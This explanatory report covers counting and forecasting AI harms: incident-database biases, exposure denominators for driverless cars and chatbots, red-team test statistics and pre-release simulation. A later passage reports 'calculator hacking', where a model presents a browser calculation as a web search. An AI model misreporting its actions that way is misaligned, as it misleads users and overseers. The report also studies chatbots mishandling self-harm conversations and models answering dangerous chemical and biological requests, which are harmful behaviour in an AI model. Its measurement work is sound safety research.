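Losses compound from stage to stage. Suppose 90% of the driverless-car crashes that reach a stage pass it, but only 50% of wrongful loan refusals do. About 53% of the crashes would pass all six stages and enter the database (0.9^6), compared with 1.6% of the refusals (0.5^6). If the two were equally common, the database would contain about 34 times as many crashes as refusals.

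This is the main reason databases favour sudden harm over slow harm. A crash happens on a particular day and leaves a damaged car, while someone who gradually stops seeing friends because of a chatbot may never give a journalist anything to report. The MIT tracker has the same limitation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative explains that the tracker's severity scale rates individual incidents and so misses harm that builds up across many of them, such as lost jobs.

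The databases also depend heavily on English-language news. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of AIAAIC's incidents were linked to the United States alone and 2% to India alone. The AIID's three largest sources were the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times. A faulty benefits system in a country with few English-language reporters could harm a million people without appearing in the databases.

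In the same data, four named people had submitted almost half of the AIID's incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the heaviest submitters are current or former editors of the database, while most other people submit only one report. By 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, most of whom submit stories they happen to come across. If one of the most active contributors stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents could fall without any change in AI.

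Articles about an incident can appear months or years later, so counts for the most recent year are usually incomplete. Delay can also create duplicates. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a report of a death and a report of the lawsuit six months later can be counted as two incidents. Dates are often uncertain too. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues analysed most closely, the records lacked a start date for the harm, so the researchers used the database's date for the incident.

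These biases are easy to see in records about children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which a child was harmed or plausibly at risk, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. A third involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation, while only 79 were mainly about addiction or compulsive use. The researchers warn against concluding that compulsive use is the smaller problem, because it develops in private and rarely leads to a news report. Every account also came from an adult source, such as a journalist, lawyer or regulator, rather than from the child.

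The 1,331 incidents also can't be converted into a number of children. One is about students at a Spanish school who made fake nude images of their classmates, and another is about TikTok recommending suicide content to vulnerable teenagers. The school could probably list the children in the images, but nobody could do the same for the teenagers who saw the videos. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates but caution that the databases may still record related events separately.

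### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Researchers can use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. The method, called capture–recapture, is best known from counting animals. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and checks what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one database holds 120 incidents of some kind, another holds 100, and 60 appear in both. The second database found half of the incidents in the first (60 of 120). If it also found half of all the incidents that occurred, its 100 entries imply a total of 200:

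estimated total = 120 × 100 ÷ 60 = 200

The two databases contain 160 distinct incidents (120 + 100 − 60), so about 40 of the estimated 200 are missing from both. The usual margin of error for chance puts the total between about 177 and 223, which looks precise.

But the calculation assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because they rely on many of the same news stories. Suppose 400 incidents occurred and newspapers covered 200. One database picks up 60% of the covered incidents, and the other independently picks up 50%. They again hold 120 and 100 incidents with 60 in common, so the formula again gives 200.

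The formula correctly estimates that newspapers covered 200 incidents, but the true total is 400. The other 200 had no chance of entering either database, so the estimate would be the same even if there had been 20,000 of them.

Copying between databases makes the estimate lower still. Agarwal and Nene list AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 of the AIID's incidents. Differences between incidents also lower the estimate, because a fatal crash will probably appear in both databases and a wrongful loan refusal in neither. Researchers can reduce this second effect by estimating crashes and loan refusals separately.

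Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If researchers fail to recognise 15 of the 60 shared incidents, the overlap falls to 45 and the estimate rises to 267. To merge the databases, Allmendinger and colleagues compared links, dates and wording, then had a language model decide which records described the same incident. They told the model to keep records separate when it was unsure, so that it wouldn't erase real incidents. This rule is sensible for building a dataset, but it would tend to make a capture–recapture estimate too high.

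A second list that doesn't depend on the news, such as hospital records or complaints to a regulator, would help most. The estimate would also have to cover people, not just incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) describes a method that combines several reporting systems, divides the incidents by period or region, and estimates how many incidents and deaths went unrecorded.

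This method would be harder to apply to AI because incidents vary so much in size. The 40 missing incidents in the example could affect 40 people or 40 million. As with escapes from test environments, one very large case could determine the average.

### Who has to report an incident

Mandatory reports could provide a list of incidents that doesn't depend on journalists. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have incident reporting, but AI doesn't yet have it on a wide scale, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

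Mengesha and colleagues describe the three main laws on reporting AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report them to the EU's AI Office. The Act's definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. California's law applies to only a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents.

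None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports, so outside researchers may not be able to compare them with the public databases. Companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission are public but are written for investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

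The filings were also least informative about the harms that affected the most people. The type of risk was missing for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole. One likely reason is that an injured person can sue, while no single person has a clear claim when disinformation harms an entire country.

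None of the three AI laws appears to require incident reports to include the number of people affected. EU data protection law, by contrast, requires a company that reports a leak of personal data to the authorities to give the approximate number of people concerned where possible. Regulators could ask for this number on AI incident forms, with separate fields for people harmed and people exposed, and accept "unknown" for either.

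## Turning incident counts into rates

To turn an incident count into a rate, you divide it by the amount of exposure behind it, such as miles driven or conversations held. This amount is the denominator. Without it, a rising count could mean that each use does more harm, that people use the system more, or that they report a larger share of the harm. The three factors multiply:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

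If an invented chatbot had 20 recorded incidents last year and has 40 this year, any of the last four rows could explain the increase:

| | Conversations | Harms per million conversations | Harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| More use | 200 million | 10 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| More harm per use | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
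| More reporting | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Safer, but much more use | 400 million | 5 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

In the bottom row, the chatbot causes half as much harm per conversation as it did last year, but twice as much in total.

Self-driving cars in the United States seem to have followed a pattern like the one in the bottom row. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 in the records of NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles.

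The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven about 170 million miles in total by December, and the researchers scaled this up using the average of two figures for its market share, 49% and 68%. The 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, so using it assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. Using only one of these figures would give a 2025 rate of 4.4 or 7.5, both lower than the 2024 rate.

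A change in reporting is harder to rule out. Companies originally had to report even trivial contact. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the threshold from June 2025 was closer to the one for human drivers reporting crashes to the police. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 crashes, so the new rule would account for the whole improvement if it had kept about 740 crashes out of the data. That would be a lot of crashes to exclude in half a year, but Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of the crashes in their 2021–2024 sample were serious enough that a person would or might have reported them to the police. Counting only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag would avoid most of this problem, because companies had to report those under both rules.

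### A method that allows for no answer

Mengesha and colleagues start with a question template that requires analysts to state what they are counting. It has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For self-driving cars, the question is how many crashes with injury or property damage happen per million miles on American public roads in a calendar year.

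The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods. The evidence falls into four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as with crash filings.
2. The analyst combines partial sources and exposure proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for an exposure nobody has measured.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst gives no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

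The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result.

The researchers also give each estimate an uncertainty factor. With a factor of 2, an estimate of 4 million has a 95% range of 2 to 8 million. They use a log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that can't be negative and that analysts are likely to misjudge by a multiple. Analysts choose the factors by judgement, so the factors can make a result look more certain than it is.

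With H for harm, E for exposure and 1 and 2 for the two periods, the trends are:

change in exposure = ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)

change in harm per exposure = ln(H₂ ÷ H₁) − ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)

A computer draws random values for all four quantities many times and records which of these combinations each draw produces:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
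| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend changes by less than about 5%, the draw counts as unclassifiable. Incident databases play a small part in this because the minimum they set for harm matters only when it is close to the estimate.

For the self-driving cars, the result was 91% mitigating, 7% unclassifiable and 2% escalating. The uncertainty factor for the crash counts was only 1.1, which doesn't seem to allow for the new reporting rule.

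### The case study on chatbots and self-harm

The main case study covers conversations in which Americans seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates in how many of these conversations each year a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Nobody publishes that number, and the incident databases were little help because they jump from 2 cases to as many as 110,025, so the researchers built a Tier 2 estimate.

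The estimate starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Taking 18% of these to be American, and using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots, gives 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. If 0.15% of them have a conversation with signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users, that comes to about 365,000 such conversations a week in December 2025.

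For the share of bad replies, they used OpenAI's results on difficult test conversations: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The yearly totals are:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

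The classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence: 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. Most of the 31.6% comes from an extra step that moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is uncertain. Without that step, the same inputs give about 82% mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% unclassifiable.

The 4 million is not a credible count of harmful conversations, because it comes from applying failure rates from deliberately difficult tests to ordinary use. The trend is more credible. If the real failure rate was a tenth of the test rate in both years, both totals would be ten times too high, but the ratio between them would be correct. Classifier error in the 0.15% would cancel out in the same way if it stayed constant.

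Errors that change over time don't cancel out. The study uses the same 0.15% throughout, so estimated exposure triples only because the number of users does. If ChatGPT's newer users are in crisis more or less often than its early ones, the estimate won't reflect that. The study also applies OpenAI's failure rates to every chatbot, including character apps popular with teenagers, even though OpenAI's share of the market was shrinking.

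The improvement might also have been smaller in practice than in tests, as OpenAI estimated it was for conversations about psychosis and mania. If bad replies fell by only 65% from August 2025, and the number of users grew steadily, the share for the whole year would be about 38% instead of 33%, which would still count as mitigating.

Although 2025 had more bad conversations in total than 2024, it ended with fewer per month than it began with. On the study's assumptions, and again assuming steady growth in users, bad conversations fell from about 650,000 in July 2025 to about 130,000 in December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

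### When there is no usable denominator

The paper left three of its five questions unclassified. One was about wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Campaigners have documented a few a year, but nobody knows how many searches state and local police run. Another was about AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most failed attacks go unrecorded.

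For investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the useful denominator is the number of scam attempts that reach people, which nobody knows. Using an easily available number instead can be worse than calculating no rate. For example, about 249 million American adults use the internet, and that number has hardly changed since 2023. If we divided the number of victims by it, any increase in victims would look like an increase in harm per exposed person, even if scammers had just sent twice as many messages.

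### Correcting for delay, use and media attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods that health agencies use to track epidemics. It starts with incidents from the AIID and corrects for three distortions.

The first correction deals with recent incidents that journalists haven't reported yet:

estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far ÷ share normally recorded by now

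If 40% of incidents normally reach the database within a month, six recorded incidents from last month suggest a true total of 15. The researchers then adjust for exposure, using a proxy where necessary, and for media attention, which they measure by Google searches. They use statistical models to sort the months into phases, from no recorded incidents, through rapid growth, to a rare and controlled hazard.

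They tested this on self-driving cars, using 75 incidents and 565 reports from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean delay between incident and report was 170 days, but the curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of the average.

The denominator was the miles that companies reported driving autonomously in California. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat and the rate fell slightly, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

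Miles are a sensible measure of exposure to crashes, but these miles don't match the incidents. Some of the incidents happened outside California, and the mileage is incomplete. Teoh and colleagues' figures for Waymo add up to about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. The state series never exceeds 1.05 million miles a month, so its total for any year is at most 12.6 million. It comes from reports on testing, which probably leave out much of Waymo's commercial service. If the missing miles grew over time, the true rate fell faster than the calculation shows.

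California also requires companies to report collisions, so Abraham and colleagues could check their results against those reports. The correlation between the database's monthly counts and the collision reports was just 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting the series by two months to allow for reporting delay raised it only to 0.20. Months fell in the same phase in both sources 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

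Incident counts based on media reports can rise even when reported collisions fall. The self-driving taxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none, but the database showed an increase in incidents, which the researchers attribute to the media coverage. They had not adjusted the self-driving car data for media coverage because they considered such spikes short-lived.

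The researchers conclude that "this and all similar model-centric pipelines" are inadequate for determining risk. They recommend that experts decide which phase a hazard is in, using the models as one input. To show how this could work, they read the incident reports and identified Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's arrival and exit as the main turning points. This approach is reasonable, but the researchers already knew the history. A fairer test would use experts who hadn't seen the collision data, and a hazard whose history they didn't know.

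### Counting stars instead of deepfakes

Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven. For this case, with 296 incidents and 1,114 reports from March 2017 to September 2025, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark that any user can give a project with one click. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake programs and reduced each star's weight with age, because old software falls out of use:

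weight of a star = 0.5^(age in months ÷ 24)

A star therefore counts half after two years and a quarter after four.

Recorded incidents surged in 2023, but after the corrections, the main shift came in March 2022, and the signal stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Half-lives of 6 and 12 months also gave a lasting increase at around that time, so the choice of a 24-month half-life doesn't explain the shift.

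The corrected signal shows whether a month had more incidents than a model predicted from the stars, Google searches and a trend over time, so it isn't a rate. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, the most in any period, yet the signal returned almost to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the denominator had merely grown faster than the incidents. Their three forecasts for the next year ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month.

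GitHub stars are a much weaker proxy for exposure than miles driven. A car has to be on the road to crash, but someone can star a program and never run it, and a scammer can use a deepfake website without visiting GitHub. If incidents triple while stars double, incidents per star rise by 50%, but if use quadruples over the same period, incidents per use fall by 25%. Media attention can also raise both stars and reported incidents, so dividing one by the other may hide a real change. Stars can show roughly when the tools became popular with programmers, but not whether each use has become more harmful.

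### Crashes per mile on the same roads

Research on driverless taxis shows how useful a good denominator is. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, started with 1,692 crash records from 2021 to 2024. These covered 977 distinct incidents, of which 736 were real crashes on public roads with the automation in use. To make these crashes comparable with police records, the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash.

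The comparison covers only Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag reports 900,509 for human drivers in about 222 billion miles. The rates are 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's is 68% lower. Even if the researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would still be 37% lower.

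The human figures come from the same years and urban areas. They exclude motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't operate at the time. This matching matters because crash rates vary widely between places. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a fleet of average human drivers went from driving 90% of its miles in Phoenix and 10% in San Francisco to an even split, its rate would rise from 2.4 to 4.3 even though nobody drove worse. Similarly, a chatbot that attracts more teenagers or more people in crisis could cause more harm per conversation without any change in the model.

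Waymo goes further than IIHS by weighting the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human rate accordingly. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an adjusted human rate of 3.77. Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, but it publishes the mileage and the crash identifiers, so other researchers can check it.

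The two rates have to count the same thing in the numerator as well. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they should.

Even this method is unreliable when a fleet has driven few miles. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but it had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate for the four cities, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or one fewer would greatly change the result. Teoh and colleagues also say that reading every crash description by hand won't be sustainable as fleets grow.

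Researchers can still compare types of crash when companies publish no mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash descriptions from all operators and compared the mix of crash types with that for human drivers. Above a certain severity, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The number of times a car is rear-ended is a rough measure of its time in traffic, though it would be misleading if driverless cars braked so abruptly that more drivers ran into them.

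The same approach could compare the mix of failures in two chatbots without any user numbers. But it can't show which chatbot fails more often, and a chatbot that improved in one respect would seem to get worse in others, because the shares of the different failures always add up to 100%.

### Patients exposed, from drug sales

Drug makers usually don't know who takes their products, but they know how much they sell. Their regular safety reports to regulators include an estimate of how many patients have been exposed, which they often calculate from sales:

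patient-years = tablets sold × strength of each tablet ÷ (daily dose × 365)

A patient-year is one person taking a drug for one year. If a company sells 73 million 10 mg tablets and the usual dose is 20 mg a day, it has sold 36.5 million days of treatment, or 100,000 patient-years. Fifty reports of liver damage would be one report per 2,000 patient-years. If a typical course lasts three months, about 400,000 people took the drug.

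This is only a reporting rate, since doctors and patients don't report every side effect. Some tablets also go unused, and some patients take more or less than the usual dose. Still, the company can use the usual dose and length of treatment to convert sales into a number of patients, and it can estimate the error in that number.

A chatbot company could estimate how many people use its product by dividing total conversations by the average number per user, much as a drug maker divides tablets sold by the usual dose. Outsiders rarely have either number. Conversations would be a better unit than tokens processed, which are the closest equivalent to tablets sold but a poor guide to how many people use a chatbot, since it has no usual dose.

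An AI product also changes more often than a drug. A 10 mg tablet sold in December contains the same drug as one sold in July, but in the self-harm study, the assumed share of bad replies from ChatGPT fell from 60% to 8% between those months, under the same product name. A yearly total of conversations would mix very different risks, so a company would have to count conversations separately for each version of the model.

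Chatbots also lack a baseline. Police records show how often people crash on the streets where Waymo operates, and drug trials compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't. No comparable records show what happens to people in a crisis who talk to a friend, search the web or tell nobody. With published conversation counts, researchers could calculate whether a chatbot is becoming safer per use, but they would also have to study people who don't use chatbots to find out whether it is safer than the alternatives.

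## Using an exposure estimate to decide on a release

Before a release, a company has no incidents or conversations to count, so it has to forecast how many people its system will reach. A new model in an existing product starts with roughly the same exposed population as the old one, but for a new product the company needs other evidence.

### Forecasting the number of users

A developer can forecast exposure from comparable launches. Suppose a bank with 10 million customers plans to add an AI assistant to its app. Its last three new features attracted 2%, 5% and 12% of customers within three months, so the assistant might reach between 200,000 and 1.2 million people, with a middle estimate of 500,000. The bank should include its failed launches, which are easy to forget, and state what date the forecast is for. Google's Gemini app grew from 90 million to 350 million users in five months,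 so a forecast for launch day can soon be far too low.

A waiting list gives more direct evidence. If 400,000 people sign up and the company invites a random 10,000, it may find that 6,000 start using the product and have four conversations a week each. That implies 240,000 users and 960,000 conversations a week for the whole list. The list leaves out everyone who will hear about the product later, and people who sign up early are probably more eager to use it than people who sign up later.

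Computing capacity sets an upper limit on exposure. Servers that can handle 3 million conversations a week limit exposure to 750,000 people if each person holds four conversations, but to 3 million if each holds only one. The limit on conversations is therefore firmer than the limit on people, but it lasts only until the company adds servers. Capacity also doesn't limit the number of third parties exposed, because a single conversation can produce a message that goes to thousands of people.

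### Why a clean test proves so little

Suppose a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a rate of up to 0.3% is still reasonably compatible with the result. For n tests without a failure, the general formula is:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% confidence limit. In a million real contacts, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in a million contacts, the company would need 3 million tests without a failure.

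Kaur (2026) applied this reasoning to eight published sets of test prompts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a set of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of missing the problem. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets had 2,100. But for a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets are that large, so ordinary tests are quite good at ruling out common failures.

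The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt, and a model that passes one version will probably pass the others. With groups of ten similar prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 tests provide about as much information as 526 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.3% to nearly 0.6%. If real users ask about things that the tests don't cover, passing every test sets no limit on the failure rate in real use.

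Companies don't always publish enough to apply the rule. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that a reported 0% doesn't show that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials or explains the rounding. A rate that rounds to 0.0% can be almost 0.05%, or nearly 500 failures in a million contacts.

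### Releasing in stages

A company can limit exposure by first releasing the system to a few users and learning from the results, which software engineers call a canary release. In a shadow deployment, which often comes earlier, the new model processes real requests but users never see its answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends requiring evidence from both before giving a new scheduling policy (the rules that allocate work) more authority over live work.

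The rule of three shows how quickly a company can expand. If a stage with n conversations has no failures, the highest plausible rate is 3 ÷ n. If the next stage is k times as large, the number of failures it could plausibly contain is:

(3 ÷ n) × (k × n) = 3k

The number of failures a company risks in the next stage depends on how many times larger that stage is, not on the size of the current one. A tenfold expansion risks about 30 failures, whether it is from 1,000 conversations to 10,000 or from 100,000 to a million. Doubling reduces this to six. But getting from 1,000 conversations to a million takes ten doublings and only three tenfold steps, so the more cautious plan is much slower.

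This calculation assumes that the company detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. Staging is less useful for harms that develop slowly. A two-week stage can reveal that a chatbot gives wrong drug doses, but not that people come to depend on it over six months. The first users should be a random sample of the people who will eventually get the system, because enthusiastic volunteers may use it differently.

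*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a small stage exposes someone to the risk the company is trying to measure. Replaying old requests avoids this. *FIRE* (2026) describes isolated test systems that replay billions of real requests a day. These systems crashed more than 200,000 times in 90 days without directly affecting the machines that serve users. But old records often can't show what a changed AI agent would do, because its first different action can lead to a situation that nobody has recorded.

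Some failures will be types that nobody thought to test for. Suppose 1,000 test sessions reveal 40 types of failure that each occurred only once. A classic estimate, developed for counting species, gives about a 40 in 1,000, or 4%, chance that the next session will reveal a new type. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. The method calculates an upper limit on that chance after every session, and the limit remains valid however often the developer checks it.

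They tested the rule on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 types. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. With a model doing most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943. A 10% limit is very high for a product with millions of sessions, although many of the new types would presumably be minor.

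### Extrapolating from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary testing to measure. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a prompt that usually gets a safe answer might get a dangerous one once in 10,000 tries. The researchers estimate this probability for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

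Their extrapolation assumes that −ln(p), where p is the probability of a dangerous answer, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. With invented numbers and a factor of 0.6, the forecast looks like this:

| Number of prompts | −ln(p) for the riskiest prompt | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.6% |
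| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8.3% |

A company that tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failures, but according to the forecast, a release with 100,000 prompts would include one prompt on which the system fails about one time in twelve.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error for the riskiest prompt was about a factor of 50. When they used 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer, the average error was about a factor of 20. The test and "deployment" prompts came from the same source, so the study doesn't show how accurate the forecasts would be if real users asked different things.

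Another approach is to make the failure more common on purpose. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. The method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

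They also showed that sampling one answer per prompt can be misleading. One small Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

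*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents the most recent of these methods, which can measure even rarer failures in models that developers have trained further to be safer. The method reverses the effect of that training until failures are common, measures the rate there and extrapolates back to the safer model. With about 1,000 labelled answers, it could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. It needs both versions of the model and their word-by-word probabilities, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

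These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given set of prompts. To forecast the number of failures after release, a company also has to know how often people will send prompts like those.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to solve this by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. After release, the researchers repeat the measurement on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

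OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median error across several GPT-5 models was a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

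The test for GPT-5.4 was the strictest, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better where rates changed substantially, in eight of 11 categories. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

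Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI expects to reduce. Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. In a test with 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, a second model imitated their responses. When it had access to the original code and records, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance.

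Outsiders can use the same method with public conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with the WildChat collection, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. That is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy, since the WildChat conversations are from 2023 and 2024.

If the head count could be off by a factor of three and the failure rate by a factor of 1.5, and the two errors are unrelated, the forecast could be off by a factor of about 3.2. The failure rate adds little to that uncertainty, so for common failures a better head count would improve the forecast more than a better simulation.

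OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, a failure just below that limit could occur almost 90,000 times a week.

### Should wider reach mean stricter requirements?

The argument for stricter requirements has four premises:

1. If the risk per person stays the same, expected harm grows with the number of people exposed.
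2. Whoever approves a release should care about the total harm, as well as the risk to each person.
3. The failure rate they can accept therefore falls as the number of people exposed rises.
4. Showing that a failure rate is lower takes more evidence.

The first premise follows from the expected-harm formula, and the fourth from the rule of three. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third.

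One objection to the third premise is that benefits also grow with use. If a medical chatbot helps 1,000 people for each person it harms, that ratio is the same with a thousand users or a hundred million. Kaur's formula for the amount of evidence needed makes the objection precise, because it uses the ratio of the harm from an unsafe release to the harm from an unnecessary delay. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and initially considers harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 equally likely. The regulator would need about 9,200 tests without a failure before approving the release. If having ten times as many users makes both mistakes ten times as bad, the ratio stays at 100 and the number of tests doesn't change.

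The cost of testing hardly depends on the number of users. Suppose extra testing costs $1 million and prevents one serious injury per 100,000 users. With 10,000 users, that is $10 million per injury prevented, and with 10 million users it is $10,000. This is a good reason to demand more testing of widely used systems, even when their benefits clearly outweigh their harms. It's a weaker reason for a long delay, because delaying a widely used system also denies its benefits to more people.

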